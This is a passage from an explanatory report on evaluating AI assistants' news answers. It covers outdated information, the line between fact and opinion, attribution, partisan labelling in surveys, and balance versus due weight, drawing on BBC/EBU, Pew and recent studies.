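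"How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" was much harder. The earthquake struck in March 2025, about two months before the test, but 47 percent of the answers had significant issues even after the BBC/EBU team excluded sourcing issues. Only one of the 30 questions had a higher rate. Yle's journalists noticed that assistants often combine articles from different days when a story is developing. An answer that mixes a death toll from the third day with one from the third week isn't right for any day, even if each count was right when it was reported.

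### Why answers go out of date

An assistant can give an outdated fact because it relies on old training data, because its search returns old pages, or because it doesn't use the newer pages it finds.

American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. When the magazine Wired asked ChatGPT about it hours later, it replied, "That didn't happen." The model's training data ended in September 2024, but two days after the raid ChatGPT searched the web and answered the same question correctly, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in between, so the mistake more likely came from the step where the product decides whether a question needs a search. AI companies don't disclose how that step works.

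Copilot made a different mistake when it told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Its source was a BBC article from 2006. A grader can catch this by checking the date, but shouldn't reject every old page. NATO's founding treaty, from 1949, is still the best source on what its members have promised each other. The grader has to check whether anything relevant has changed since the page appeared.

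Sometimes an assistant has the right information and doesn't use it. Copilot told the Dutch broadcaster NOS that Francis was the current pope and, in the same answer, that he had died on April 21. Gemini wrote in May 2025 as if Donald Trump might win a second term, although it cited a White House page that had the correct information.

### A test on the same day's news

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, measured how well chatbots keep up with the news. From February 9 to 22, 2026, they collected each day's articles from six BBC services in English, Arabic, French, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. They used a language model to turn the articles into 150 five-option multiple-choice questions a day, or 2,100 in all. Six chatbots with web search answered each day's questions that same day.

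| Chatbot | All questions | Hindi questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 90.0% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 88.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 54.6% |

These scores are impressive for events the BBC had reported only hours earlier, and the companies have released stronger models since. But people rarely give a chatbot five options to choose from. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the options from one day's questions in April, average accuracy fell from 87 percent to about 70 percent. The drop ranged from 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 22 for GPT-4o mini.

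Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79 percent, compared with 89 to 91 percent for the other services. The models parsed the questions correctly, but their searches often returned English pages with different details. Asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, GPT-5 answered 10 percent, a figure common in English reports, while the BBC's Hindi article had 7 percent. The chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. The test itself may explain part of the gap, because all the requests came from American servers and BBC Hindi publishes more local stories, which are harder to find.

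Three AI judges sorted the 1,497 errors by cause and attributed 71.5 percent to retrieval. In 38.8 percent of the errors, the chatbot found nothing relevant enough, and in 32.7 percent it found a related page with different details. In another 8.2 percent, it found evidence but overrode it. The judges attributed only 1.8 percent to confused dates or outdated information. Suzgun and colleagues think this is too low, because an outdated page often looks like a related page with different details. For example, GPT-5 said that Morocco had evacuated 50,000 people from a flooded city, while the BBC's figure was 180,000. The lower number may well have been an earlier count.

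When web search was turned off and the assistants had to rely on their training data alone, their accuracy on the American and Canadian questions dropped from between 89 and 97 percent to between 51 and 61 percent. Guessing would give 20 percent.

The test measures more than timeliness, since some questions were about old facts that were in the news, such as the size of a Florida land grant in 1813. It also uses the BBC as the answer key. For a question about American tariff revenue in the previous year, the BBC's figure was $240 billion. Gemini 3 Pro also found estimates of $264 billion, $287 billion and $320 billion, answered $320 billion, and was marked wrong. That grade may have been right, but it depended on treating one outlet's number as what was known that day.

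### Grading by the date of the answer

Most graders who have thought about the problem judge a claim by what was known when the assistant made it. Wilde and colleagues give their fact-checkers the date of each answer so they can do this. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, applies the same rule to politicians' statements.

Grading with hindsight rewards luck. On February 19, 2026, Trump said that the world would find out over "probably 10 days" whether there would be a deal with Iran. An assistant that wrote on February 22 that he was considering a limited strike was right for that day. An assistant that wrote that the United States would certainly bomb Iran within a week would look better now, because the bombing began on February 28, but it had no public evidence for its certainty. Rewarding the second answer would give developers a reason to build assistants that make confident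 predictions.

The rule can be hard to apply because graders have to decide when something became known. Since February 2026, reporters at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, have asked several chatbots about false claims just before publishing a fact-check and again afterward. They found 39 major errors in the first five months. An error is more excusable before the fact-check appears, since the chatbot may have to piece the evidence together itself.

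Only some chatbots used the new information. Every model that had mistaken a fake photo of a Ryanair plane window for a real one corrected itself. Two Gemini models still identified a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission as genuine. Grok withdrew a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani but then incorrectly stated that he was not the mayor of New York. Google objected that Full Fact had used out-of-date models through a developer channel, and said that Google's own website debunked the same claims when Google retested them.

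NewsBench's fact-checkers also mark a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicts it, so ambiguous or legitimately disputed claims count as true. This is sensible in the first days of a war, but it lets an old claim pass for as long as the evidence against it remains unclear. Even when given the date, the experts scored only 0.39 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. They mostly disagreed about how strictly to read the wording, as with the claim about "most states" and the UN Security Council. Another answer said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile program had expired when some remained. A lenient grader may treat that as roughly up to date, while a strict one will call it false.

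### Whose update counts

To call an answer stale, a grader must believe that something newer has replaced it. This takes less judgment when people agree on who has the authority to replace it.

**Court rulings** are fairly easy to check for timeliness because the legal system has rules about which decision replaces which. Until the appeals court decides NewsGuard's case against the FTC, an up-to-date answer should include the judge's refusal to block the agency and the appeal. NewsGuard's supporters and critics can agree on that even if they disagree about whether the judge was right. But the ruling doesn't settle whether the FTC treated NewsGuard fairly, and an assistant that claimed it did would be taking a side, however recent the ruling was.

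**Death tolls** are harder to judge when people don't trust the authority that counts the dead. Suppose an earthquake hits a country in a civil war. The government reports 3,000 deaths on Monday, an opposition group with doctors in the area reports 4,500 on Friday, and the government raises its figure to 3,100 on Saturday. The government's figure is the newest, but someone who trusts the opposition will think that an assistant that switched from 4,500 to 3,100 became less accurate. Knowing which figure is newest doesn't settle this, because the two sides disagree about whose count to follow.

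A scientific consensus can weaken without any single event overturning it. In September 2020, PolitiFact's *Tucker Carlson guest airs debunked conspiracy theory* (2020) rejected the claim that the COVID-19 virus was created in a lab, partly because researchers said that nobody could have manipulated it. PolitiFact withdrew the verdict in May 2021 and called the claim unsupported and in dispute. Its note cited no new discovery, only that more people now disputed what the researchers had said. Under the date rule, an answer from October 2020 that called the theory debunked would probably pass, and the same answer from June 2021 would fail. For the months in between, graders would have to decide how much dissent is enough to fail the answer. A critic could also say that the researchers never had the evidence for such a confident claim, so even the October answer presented a common belief as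 knowledge.

The hardest case is when an official source changes but the evidence doesn't. On November 19, 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, changed a page on its website to call the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim." *CDC quietly changes vaccine and autism stance after years of controversy* (Rudy, 2025), published by Fox News, described this as a new stance. Experts quoted in Scientific American's *CDC Vaccine Website Promotes Antiscience Claims of Autism Ties* condemned it as anti-science.

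A grader who looked for the newest official page would have marked "vaccines do not cause autism" as out of date the next morning. But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) pointed out that the new page cited no new research. A former senior CDC official told the newspaper that several of the agency's scientists hadn't known about the change. Patient Care Online (2025) reported that another CDC page still said studies showed no relationship between vaccines and autism.

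The CDC changed the page again in July 2026 but kept the claim that the old statement isn't evidence-based, as Funk (2026) reported in *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement*. In August, Seitz and Armour (2026) reported in *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* that research under the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had yet to produce evidence of a link. So an assistant that says vaccines don't cause autism is still up to date on the science, and would be out of date only if it added that the CDC's vaccine safety page agrees. A grader who reaches this verdict has to decide that scientific findings can be replaced by new research but not by new wording from officials. That is the right decision, but it is a judgment about content, and Kennedy's supporters may well reject it.

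Even a real new study doesn't automatically replace the older ones. Suppose that earlier studies of a million children found no extra risk from a vaccine, which gives a relative risk of 1.00, and that a new study of 10,000 children finds a relative risk of 1.30. If graders weight the results by the number of children, the combined figure is:

(1,000,000 × 1.00 + 10,000 × 1.30) ÷ 1,010,000 ≈ 1.003

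The calculation assumes that the studies are equally good. If they are, an answer that led with the new study would be the most recent and also the most misleading. But the new study would deserve far more weight if it corrected a serious flaw in all the others, and only someone who understands the subject can tell whether it did.

### More current on one side

Hall wants answers to be equally up to date on each side of a dispute. An assistant could easily fail at this by setting the American government's latest explanation for the war beside an Iranian statement from the first morning. Even if both statements were accurate and properly dated, Iran would seem to have no reply.

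There is no direct evidence that this happens, because Suzgun and colleagues didn't break down their results by political side, but their findings suggest how it could. If one side of a dispute publishes mainly in Hindi and the other in English, assistants will probably be slower to find the first side's news. Publishers' blocks could have a similar effect. Grok 4 linked to the BBC in 28.5 percent of its answers and Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did, probably in part because the BBC tries to keep AI companies from copying its articles. Claude still answered 90 percent of the questions correctly, since other outlets had the same facts. Arguments may spread more slowly than facts, so an assistant could find the latest death toll but miss the latest reply from a columnist whose newspaper blocks it.

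Graders could measure timeliness by comparing the newest statement an answer uses from each side with the newest one available that day. If the answer is one day behind on the American government's statements and four days behind on the Iranian government's, it is lopsided. The comparison is with what was available because an assistant can only use old statements from a side that has said nothing new for a month. Graders can count the days without having an opinion about the war, but they have to decide who speaks for each side.

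Much of timeliness requires no judgment about the dispute. Graders can check office-holders, election dates and the status of court cases against records that nearly everyone accepts. Assistants can make the harder cases easier to grade by giving a date and a source for anything likely to change. Both sides of a civil war can check the claim that "the government's count on Saturday was 3,100," and both sides of the vaccine dispute can check that "the CDC changed its page in November 2025 without citing new research." Graders still have to judge content when they decide whether an answer that gives only the government's count is complete, or whether the CDC's new wording should change what an assistant says about vaccines.

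## Separating fact from opinion

People on both sides of the vaccine dispute can accept a sentence about what the CDC wrote, even if they disagree about whether the CDC was right. News reporters routinely rely on this, stating facts in their own voice and attributing opinions to the people who hold them. The BBC/EBU graders applied the same rule to AI assistants, whose answers had to distinguish fact from opinion and credit each opinion to the right person. To apply the rule, a grader has to know what counts as a fact, but people use the word "fact" in at least four ways.

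### Four meanings of "fact"

People may call a statement a fact because it is true, because evidence could prove or disprove it, because it describes something without judging it, or because informed people no longer argue about it. "Paris is the capital of France" meets all four conditions, but many other statements meet only some.

| Sentence | True? | Checkable? | Describes or evaluates? | Settled? |
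|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth is between 5,000 and 10,000 years old. | No | Yes | Describes | Yes, among scientists |
| The number of people in Rome when Julius Caesar died was even. | Nobody knows | No | Describes | No, though nobody argues about it |
| Slavery is wrong. | Yes, if there are moral truths | Not by evidence alone | Evaluates | Yes |
| The COVID-19 virus came from a laboratory. | Nobody knows for certain | In principle | Describes | No |

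The sentence about the Earth is checkable but false. The one about Rome is purely descriptive, but no evidence could confirm it. Almost everybody agrees that slavery is wrong, although no measurement shows it. Informed people still disagree about where the virus came from, although that is a question of fact.

Survey researchers usually classify a statement as factual if evidence could check it. Pew Research Center's *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News* (2018) defines a factual statement as one that objective evidence could prove or disprove, and an opinion as one that reflects the beliefs and values of whoever made it. *Fact-opinion differentiation* (Mettler and Mondak, 2024) uses the same definition and gives the example of a news outlet that misreports an unemployment rate of 4.4 percent as 44 percent. The outlet's claim is a false statement of fact, not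 an opinion.

Schools often teach a different definition of a fact. Mettler and Mondak praise a lesson in the sitcom *Abbott Elementary*, but the teacher's whiteboard defines a fact as something "known or proved to be true." By that definition, a false claim about the age of the Earth can't be a fact, so a pupil who had to choose between fact and opinion would have to call it an opinion. When Mettler and Mondak showed the sentence about the Earth to 2,500 Americans, only 26 percent called it a statement of fact. They suspect that many of the others thought something like "people who say that are wrong, but they're entitled to their opinion." Some may have remembered the definition from school.

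The wording of a claim is also a poor guide to whether anyone can check it. Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, collected claims that professional fact-checkers had examined and used language models to filter out the unverifiable ones, leaving 61,514. GPT-3.5 labeled 60 percent of these as opinions, and the researchers agreed with 48 of the 50 labels they checked by hand. A politician who says "I believe crime has doubled" is expressing a belief, but police statistics can still show that the belief is false.

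A grader's verdict depends on how the grader defines "fact." If a fact is any claim that can be checked, an assistant may say without attribution that the virus came from a laboratory. If a fact is any claim that is settled, the assistant has to attribute the laboratory claim to somebody, but it can say without attribution that slavery was wrong. Most people would probably prefer the second policy, but it requires more judgment about content because somebody has to decide what is settled.

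Experts don't always agree, even after checking a claim. Wilde and colleagues had experts judge whether AI answers to political questions were neutral, and their agreement was 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha. Agreement was far lower, at 0.39, on whether factual claims were true, although that task is supposedly more objective. The detailed flowchart for judging neutrality probably contributed to the difference.

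### Words that describe and judge at once

Some words make it hard to separate description from evaluation. If a historian calls a king cruel, we learn something about how the king treated people and that the historian condemns it. In 1985, the philosopher Bernard Williams called such concepts "thick." Courage, treachery and brutality are other examples. Philosophers contrast them with thin concepts, such as good and wrong, which evaluate a thing but barely describe it. Facts limit how we can use a thick word, so nobody could sensibly call a woman a coward for running into a burning house to save a child.

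The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that a thick word like "cruel" can't be split into a description and a value judgment. He was objecting to analyses along the lines of R. M. Hare's, in which "cruel" means "causes great suffering," which a grader can check, plus a feeling of disapproval, which a grader can attribute to the speaker. Putnam said the descriptive half doesn't match how we use the word. Before anesthetics, surgeons caused terrible pain without being cruel, and a person can be cruel without causing any obvious pain, for example by setting out to ruin a young person's talent. To repair the description, we have to ask whether the suffering was justified, which is already a question about values. Putnam called this the entanglement of fact and value.

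Putnam's argument is less of a problem for graders than it might seem, because people can learn how others use a thick word without sharing their values. An atheist can predict fairly well which jokes a bishop will call blasphemous. But this works only if the people who use the word agree about when it applies, and on contested topics they often don't.

"Dictator," for example, describes a ruler whom no court, parliament or election can restrain, and also condemns that ruler. When the broadcasters asked whether Viktor Orbán was a dictator, he was Hungary's prime minister and had won four elections in a row. His critics argued that he had weakened the courts and the press so much that the elections were no longer fair. Supporters and critics could agree on the facts about every law Orbán had passed and still disagree about the word, because there is no agreed threshold for how much restraint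 has to disappear. People who dislike Orbán have a motive to set that threshold low, because the word is an accusation.

Official lists can make the use of a thick word like "terrorist" easier to check. Anyone can confirm that the United States designates Hamas as a terrorist organization. But the list only records what the US government has decided. It can't settle whether a group that isn't on it, or a government that bombs civilians, should be called terrorist.

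An assistant can often avoid the problem by replacing the thick word with details. Instead of using "dictator", it could say how long Orbán had governed, what his government did to the courts and how observers rated the elections. This gives the reader more information, but the assistant still has to choose which details to include. It will seem to take a side if it lists his election victories and leaves out the newspapers that were closed, or the reverse.

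### Saying who says so

The usual reply is that a writer can report who calls Orbán a dictator without deciding whether he is one. For example, a recording of the speech is enough to confirm that an opposition leader called him a dictator.

In CheckThat!, a yearly competition for fact-checking software, people label sentences from news articles as subjective or objective, and competitors try to predict the labels. According to *AI Wizards at CheckThat! 2025* (2025), the labelers count personal opinions and sarcasm as subjective but "reported third-party opinions" as objective, so adding "her critics say" to a subjective sentence can change its label to objective.

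Attribution solves much of the problem because people with opposite views of Orbán can agree on whether an attributed sentence is accurate, and readers can see whose judgment they are getting. But no writer can attribute everything, and the choice of what to attribute can mislead readers even if each sentence is true. "According to astronomers, the Earth orbits the Sun" suggests that some reasonable people disagree. "Scientists say that vaccines do not cause autism" has a similar effect, and an assistant that wrote this while stating the CDC's new position in its own voice would have taken a side. Writers therefore have to judge which statements are open to reasonable doubt before they can decide which ones to attribute.

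The choice of verb matters too. "Said" is nearly always safer than "claimed", which suggests that the speaker may be wrong, "pointed out", which implies that the speaker is right, or "admitted", which suggests guilt.

Attribution also needs to identify a specific source. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), the BBC/EBU team's guide to the faults it found, lists vague and generic attribution as an error if it makes the answer worse. When an answer only says "some say", readers can't check who said it or ask what interest those people have. Even a precise attribution can pass on a falsehood, because "the senator said the election was stolen" can be an accurate report of a false claim. The assistant still has to decide whether the claim belongs in the answer, which is a matter of balance.

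### From 1 to 17 percent

The BBC/EBU graders found significant problems with separating opinion from fact in 6 percent of the answers, far fewer than the 31 percent with significant sourcing problems. The four assistants did about equally well. The graders separately checked for "editorialization," meaning that the assistant added a judgment that wasn't in the cited source. They checked only answers that used a participating broadcaster's content or were presented as using it, and found significant problems in 141 of 2,221, or 6 percent. Gemini had the highest rate, at 11 percent.

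Graders could identify the clearest failures without having an opinion on the subject. When the Czech broadcaster ČRo asked Copilot what NATO does, Copilot stated as a fact that membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history." The claim came from an interview with a politician, Alexandr Vondra, whom Copilot didn't name. Any grader who opens the interview can see the omission, whatever they think of NATO. Copilot also credited a finding about climate change and the Los Angeles fires to the German broadcaster ZDF, although it came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London.

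The share of answers with significant problems separating opinion from fact ranged from 1 percent at one broadcaster to 17 percent at another. For editorialization, the range was 2 to 15 percent. Some of this variation is chance, since each broadcaster graded only about 120 answers to the shared questions. If the true rate were 6 percent everywhere, each broadcaster would find about seven such answers on average, and its result would usually fall between 2 and 10 percent. A rate of 17 percent means about 20 such answers, which is too many to attribute to chance.

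Journalists in different countries may well have different ideas of what an opinion is, and this probably explains part of the variation, as it did with sourcing. But the broadcasters also graded different answers. Each one put the questions in its own language and asked for its own reporting, and the assistants responded differently. ChatGPT told Radio-Canada that Trump's trade war was aimed mainly at Canada and Mexico, while Perplexity told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that it was aimed mainly at the European Union. The team warns that it didn't design the test to compare broadcasters. Measuring how much the graders disagree would require journalists from several broadcasters to grade the same translated answers.

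### Orbán, tariffs and "positive" steps

Three of the broadcasters' questions show how quickly a grader can move from checking attribution to judging content. All three were among the six that most often led to significant problems other than sourcing, at rates of 38 to 46 percent.

When the Swedish broadcaster SVT asked Gemini "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", it replied that there was no simple answer and that "critics, including SVT and other news sources," argue that Orbán's reforms have undermined democratic institutions. SVT, which had reported such criticism but had not made it, called the answer "deeply troubling." Gemini had followed the advice to attribute opinions, but it attributed this one to the wrong source. A grader can confirm the error by checking SVT's articles, without having any view of Orbán.

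The same answer referred to a "slave law" without saying who calls it that. The law lets employers demand up to 400 hours of overtime a year and delay payment for it for up to three years. The nickname is an accusation, and the answer would have lost nothing by using only those figures, which readers can check. Gemini also wrote that commentators "point out" that Orbán is dismantling liberal democracy. At least in the English translation, that wording implies that the commentators are right, so Gemini did answer the question it had presented as complex.

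An evaluator who sorts questions by type faces a difficulty before judging any answer. NewsBench first classifies each prompt, for example as factual, normative or loaded, and then applies a different standard of neutrality to each type. An assistant should balance its answer to a normative question but correct the false premise of a loaded one. The Orbán question could plausibly fit any of these types. Forum AI keeps its full flowcharts private, so an outsider can't tell which type it would choose.

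When Radio-Canada asked "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", Copilot answered that the United States was imposing tariffs "equivalent to those applied by its trading partners." The grader objected that Copilot had presented a White House claim as indisputable "even though several economists have refuted it."

The objection combines two complaints. One is that Copilot gave the White House's account without attributing it, which a grader can check without knowing any economics. The other is that the account is wrong, which is a judgment about content and seems to be part of why the grader wanted the attribution. If a government explains how it calculates income tax and no economist objects, few graders will complain when an assistant repeats the explanation without attribution.

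The grader was probably right about the economics. The formula that the US trade representative published in April 2025 amounted to dividing the American trade deficit with a country by the value of American imports from it, and the administration then roughly halved the result. The calculation doesn't include the other country's tariffs. The administration argued that the deficit reflects all of a country's trade barriers, a view most economists reject. But if Copilot's statement was false, its main fault was inaccuracy. It was a checkable claim about a calculation, and classifying it as opinion wrongly assumes that a factual claim must be true.

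Other assistants made the opposite mistake on the same question. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster RTBF that Trump had used "simplistic, even flawed, methods" and attributed the description to RTBF, which had used neither word. An answer would have satisfied both graders if it had given the formula, the administration's reason for it and the economists' objection, and attributed each to the right source.

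When the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked ChatGPT "Is climate change getting better?", the answer mentioned "positive developments" and "positive steps in the fight against climate change." NOS objected that "positive" is a "values-based word," because some people see the same measures as inadequate or harmful. Since most of the cited sources were from NOS, readers might also attribute that judgment to NOS.

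NOS is correct that the word expresses a judgment. But the user had asked whether things were getting *better*, so an answer with no evaluation would not have answered the question. ChatGPT could have said what would count as better, such as lower emissions or slower warming, and then reported the figures. Banning all such words would also go too far, because hardly anyone would complain if an assistant called a new treatment for childhood leukemia a positive development. NOS objected to the word because people disagree about climate policy. A grader who applies the rule needs to know which values are in dispute as well as which facts.

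Graders can also mistake a factual claim for a value judgment. When Gemini said that a rapid reduction of emissions to zero is "necessary" to slow climate change, the German broadcaster ARD listed the statement as editorializing. The statement is a claim about cause and effect that climate scientists can test, even though it sounds like advice. It is also too strong, since a smaller cut would slow the warming but not stop it.

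### How people sort statements by party

The broadcasters' graders were professional journalists who followed the same instructions. Ordinary readers find it harder to separate fact from opinion, and their politics affects how they do it.

Pew asked 5,035 American adults in early 2018 to classify five factual statements, five opinions and two borderline cases. It told them that a factual statement need not be accurate and an opinion need not be one they shared. Even so, 89 percent of Democrats but only 63 percent of Republicans classified "President Barack Obama was born in the United States" as factual. Republicans did better on a statement that Social Security, Medicare and Medicaid make up the largest part of the federal budget, which 63 percent of them classified as factual, compared with 54 percent of Democrats. Democrats were more likely to mistake an opinion for a fact when it appealed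 to their side, with 37 percent classifying the claim that a $15 minimum wage is essential for the economy as factual, compared with 17 percent of Republicans.

In another part of the survey, Pew attributed some statements to The New York Times, Fox News or USA Today. This had little effect on how well people told factual statements from opinions. The exception was that Republicans correctly classified factual statements attributed to Fox News more often than Democrats did, by 77 to 69 percent.

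Mettler and Mondak's survey, which YouGov ran in March 2019, used ten of Pew's statements and two new ones. On average, respondents classified 59.9 percent of the statements correctly. Nearly half did no better than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

The researchers then tried to separate partisan mistakes from random ones. They gave a respondent with more than six correct answers an accuracy score of

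(correct answers − incorrect answers) ÷ 12

so that nine right and three wrong gives 0.5. Everyone else scored zero. They also scored how far a person's answers favored that person's own party, by treating its claims as facts and the other party's as opinions. Whatever remained was nonpartisan error. The averages were 26.9 percent accuracy, 28.5 percent partisan error and 44.6 percent nonpartisan error.

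Mettler and Mondak acknowledge that these figures overstate both accuracy and partisanship, because some guessers get more than six right by luck. People who answered by tossing a coin would average about 11 percent on each measure, but the partisan figure is still two and a half times that. People with stronger feelings for one party and against the other made more partisan errors. Education and political knowledge reduced the nonpartisan errors but had hardly any effect on the partisan ones, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to get neutral graders by choosing well-informed people.

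Some disagreement came from how the statements were worded. Pew counted as factual the statement that ISIS lost "a significant portion of its territory" in 2017, but a critic pointed out that "significant" is subjective. Mettler and Mondak now consider the statement borderline, although they kept it in the test because ISIS had lost 95 percent of its territory by the end of that year.

Part of the partisan gap may also be insincere. In *Less Partisan but No More Competent* (2025), Graham and Yair suspected that people asked to label a statement "fact" or "opinion" use the label to show whether they agree with it, because they haven't been asked whether they do. They tested this on 10,614 people in four online experiments, two in the United States in 2021 and two in Israel in 2022. A control group only classified the statements. Another group first said whether each statement was accurate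 or whether they agreed with it, before classifying it.

The extra question reduced the gap between political opponents in all four experiments, and the reduction was statistically significant in three. Graham and Yair estimate that this kind of answer had inflated the gaps by about 50 to 60 percent in the United States, so that a real gap of 10 points would look like 15 or 16, and by about 30 percent in Israel. But people's classifications didn't become significantly more accurate, because two effects roughly canceled out. Some people had known the right label and given the wrong one to make a point, while others had given the right label only because it suited their side.

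Companies that hire people to grade AI answers could copy this design cheaply by asking graders whether they agree with a statement before asking whether the assistant should have attributed it. Graders could then express their opinion of Orbán in the first answer instead of the second. This would probably reduce partisan disagreement, but the experiments give no reason to expect better grades.

### How language models do

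Companies increasingly use AI judges for this work, so it matters whether the models can tell the difference themselves. In the CheckThat! competition, their success depended heavily on instructions. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and colleagues (2025), in *CEA-LIST at CheckThat! 2025*, asked GPT-4o-mini to sort English news sentences into subjective and objective. They measured its performance with a score that gives both kinds of sentence equal weight, where 1 is perfect:

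| What the model received | Score | Share of "subjective" verdicts that matched the human labels |
|---|---|---|
| A basic prompt | 0.54 | 32% |
| A detailed prompt based on the labelers' guidelines | 0.66 | 46% |
| The detailed prompt and six labeled examples | 0.76 | 69% |

With only the basic prompt, the model called far too many sentences subjective. The prompt didn't say, for example, that the organizers count a reported opinion as objective. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and current ones would presumably score higher, but even a much better model would need to be told such conventions. More elaborate methods added little. When two models debated each sentence and a third decided, the score rose only to 0.77.

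The human labels weren't always reliable either. Elbouanani and colleagues came first in Arabic with a score of 0.69, compared with 0.59 for the second team. They think this was partly because the Arabic labels were inconsistent, which harms models trained on them more than a model that sees only a few examples.

To report an opinion correctly, a model must also separate what someone believes from what is true. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) found that GPT-4o and other models often failed to acknowledge a user's stated belief when it conflicted with what the models had learned in training. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) repeated the test on ten newer open models, using 500 true and 500 false statements in questions of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes, because the user has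 just stated the belief.

With "believe," the models were right 28 percentage points more often when the statement was true than when it was false. The gap grew to 50 points with "vaguely remember" and reversed with "seriously doubt," where the models did 14 points better on false statements. A sample of their written reasoning suggests this happened because they often checked whether the statement was true, which wasn't the question. On false statements in the sample, they got 25 percent right when they did this and 76 percent when they didn't.

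For verbs like "believe" and "think," Nguyen and Salim found that telling the models not to fact-check raised their accuracy on false statements from 48 to 81 percent, while telling them to fact-check lowered it to 37 percent. The models could therefore do the task, but they tended to judge whether the statement was true instead. Nguyen and Salim didn't test the leading commercial models, and a user's own belief is a simpler case than a minister's belief in a news story.

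These models treated a question about someone's opinion as a question about the facts, the reverse of Copilot's mistake of presenting a politician's opinion as fact in the NATO interview. But an assistant told never to fact-check would repeat a minister's false claim in a news answer without correcting it. It would be better for the assistant to state what the minister believes in one sentence and what the evidence shows in another.

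## Balance, omission and how much room each view gets

An assistant can separate a minister's belief from the evidence and still leave out what the reader most needs to know. When the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked whether climate change was getting better, ChatGPT replied that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events "analyzed" in 2024. The researchers behind the figures had recorded 219 events but had enough information to study only 29. Climate change had intensified 25 of those 29, or 86 percent, while ChatGPT's answer implied a more reassuring 11 percent.

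A strict grader could fail the answer for wrongly using the word "analyzed." If ChatGPT had written "recorded" instead, every number would have been right and current, the source would have supported them, and no opinion would have been presented as fact. The answer could then have met all four standards, and readers would still have concluded that climate change rarely makes the weather worse.

The BBC/EBU graders marked omissions separately, as missing context. They asked whether an answer gave a non-expert enough information, and enough of the relevant perspectives, to understand the subject without being misled. They found significant problems in 14 percent of answers. Copilot had the highest rate, at 23 percent, and the other three assistants were at around 10 percent. The Swedish broadcaster SVT blamed Copilot's short answers. That is plausible, but people will soon stop reading an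 assistant that includes everything.

Some omissions are easy to find. When the Czech broadcaster asked about China's exports, Copilot based its answer on an article about a radio debate but reported only one of the two opposing views. A grader who opens the article can see what is missing without knowing anything about Chinese trade.

Most omissions are harder to judge because every answer leaves out nearly everything said about its subject. An account of why the United States and Israel bombed Iran could begin with the strikes of June 2025, Trump's withdrawal from the nuclear deal in 2018, the seizure of the American embassy in 1979, or the coup that Britain and the United States backed in 1953. All of these events happened, but supporters and critics of the war will disagree about which ones a fair answer has to mention, so a grader who marks one as missing has made a judgment about content.

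### Equal space and due weight

A rule about space might spare graders that judgment. The simplest is **equal space**, which gives each side the same number of words. Counting words is easy, but the grader first has to decide what the sides are. Suppose an answer about a carbon tax gives 100 words to its supporters, 100 to people who think it costs too much and 100 to people who think it is too weak to work. A grader who counts three sides will call this fair, but one who groups both kinds of critics together as opponents will object that they got two thirds of the space.

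The grader also has to exclude some views. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) points out that giving every opinion equal opportunities would include defenses of Nazism, which could violate constitutions or human rights. So in practice, equal space goes only to views that somebody has already judged respectable.

**Due weight** gives views space in proportion to their standing in the evidence or among reliable sources. Wikipedia's editors follow a version of this rule, which is why the article on the Earth doesn't spend half its length on the theory that it is flat. The result depends on whose views the grader counts. Imagine a 300-word answer about whether humans are warming the climate, in a country where 40 percent of the public doubts it:

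- Equal space gives the doubters 150 words.
- Space in proportion to public opinion gives them 120.
- Space in proportion to the research papers in the survey that Anderson cited, none of which rejected human-caused warming, gives them none.

Someone who allots space to views on climate change by counting research papers, not public support, has decided that scientists' opinions are evidence about the climate and the public's are not. That choice is right, but it isn't neutral. Questions of value have no comparable literature to count, and allotting space by public support would favor the majority. Stray and colleagues avoid counting words on such questions by defining a neutral answer as one that people on both sides approve of.

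Due weight also depends on how a grader rates sources. If the grader discounts Al Jazeera and Iranian state media as state-controlled, few of the remaining sources may present Iran's account of the war, so that account will get little space. People who disagree about how to rate Al Jazeera will therefore also disagree about whether an answer is balanced.

Writing the rule into an AI judge's instructions may not change much. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) compares Wikipedia with Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI generates with AI. The researchers gave several AI judges a definition of neutrality, which included presenting significant viewpoints proportionally and not exaggerating fringe ones. They then had the judges grade 100 pairs of articles again without the definition. About 86 percent of the verdicts stayed exactly the same, and about 94 percent kept the same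 direction. The judges apparently applied a similar standard of neutrality by default, and presumably their own standard for which views are fringe.

### False balance on climate change

British broadcasters must be impartial, and for years the BBC often covered climate change like a dispute between political parties, with a guest from each side. In 2011 the geneticist Steve Jones reviewed its science coverage for its governing body and concluded that the BBC applied its impartiality rules too rigidly and gave marginal opinions too much attention.

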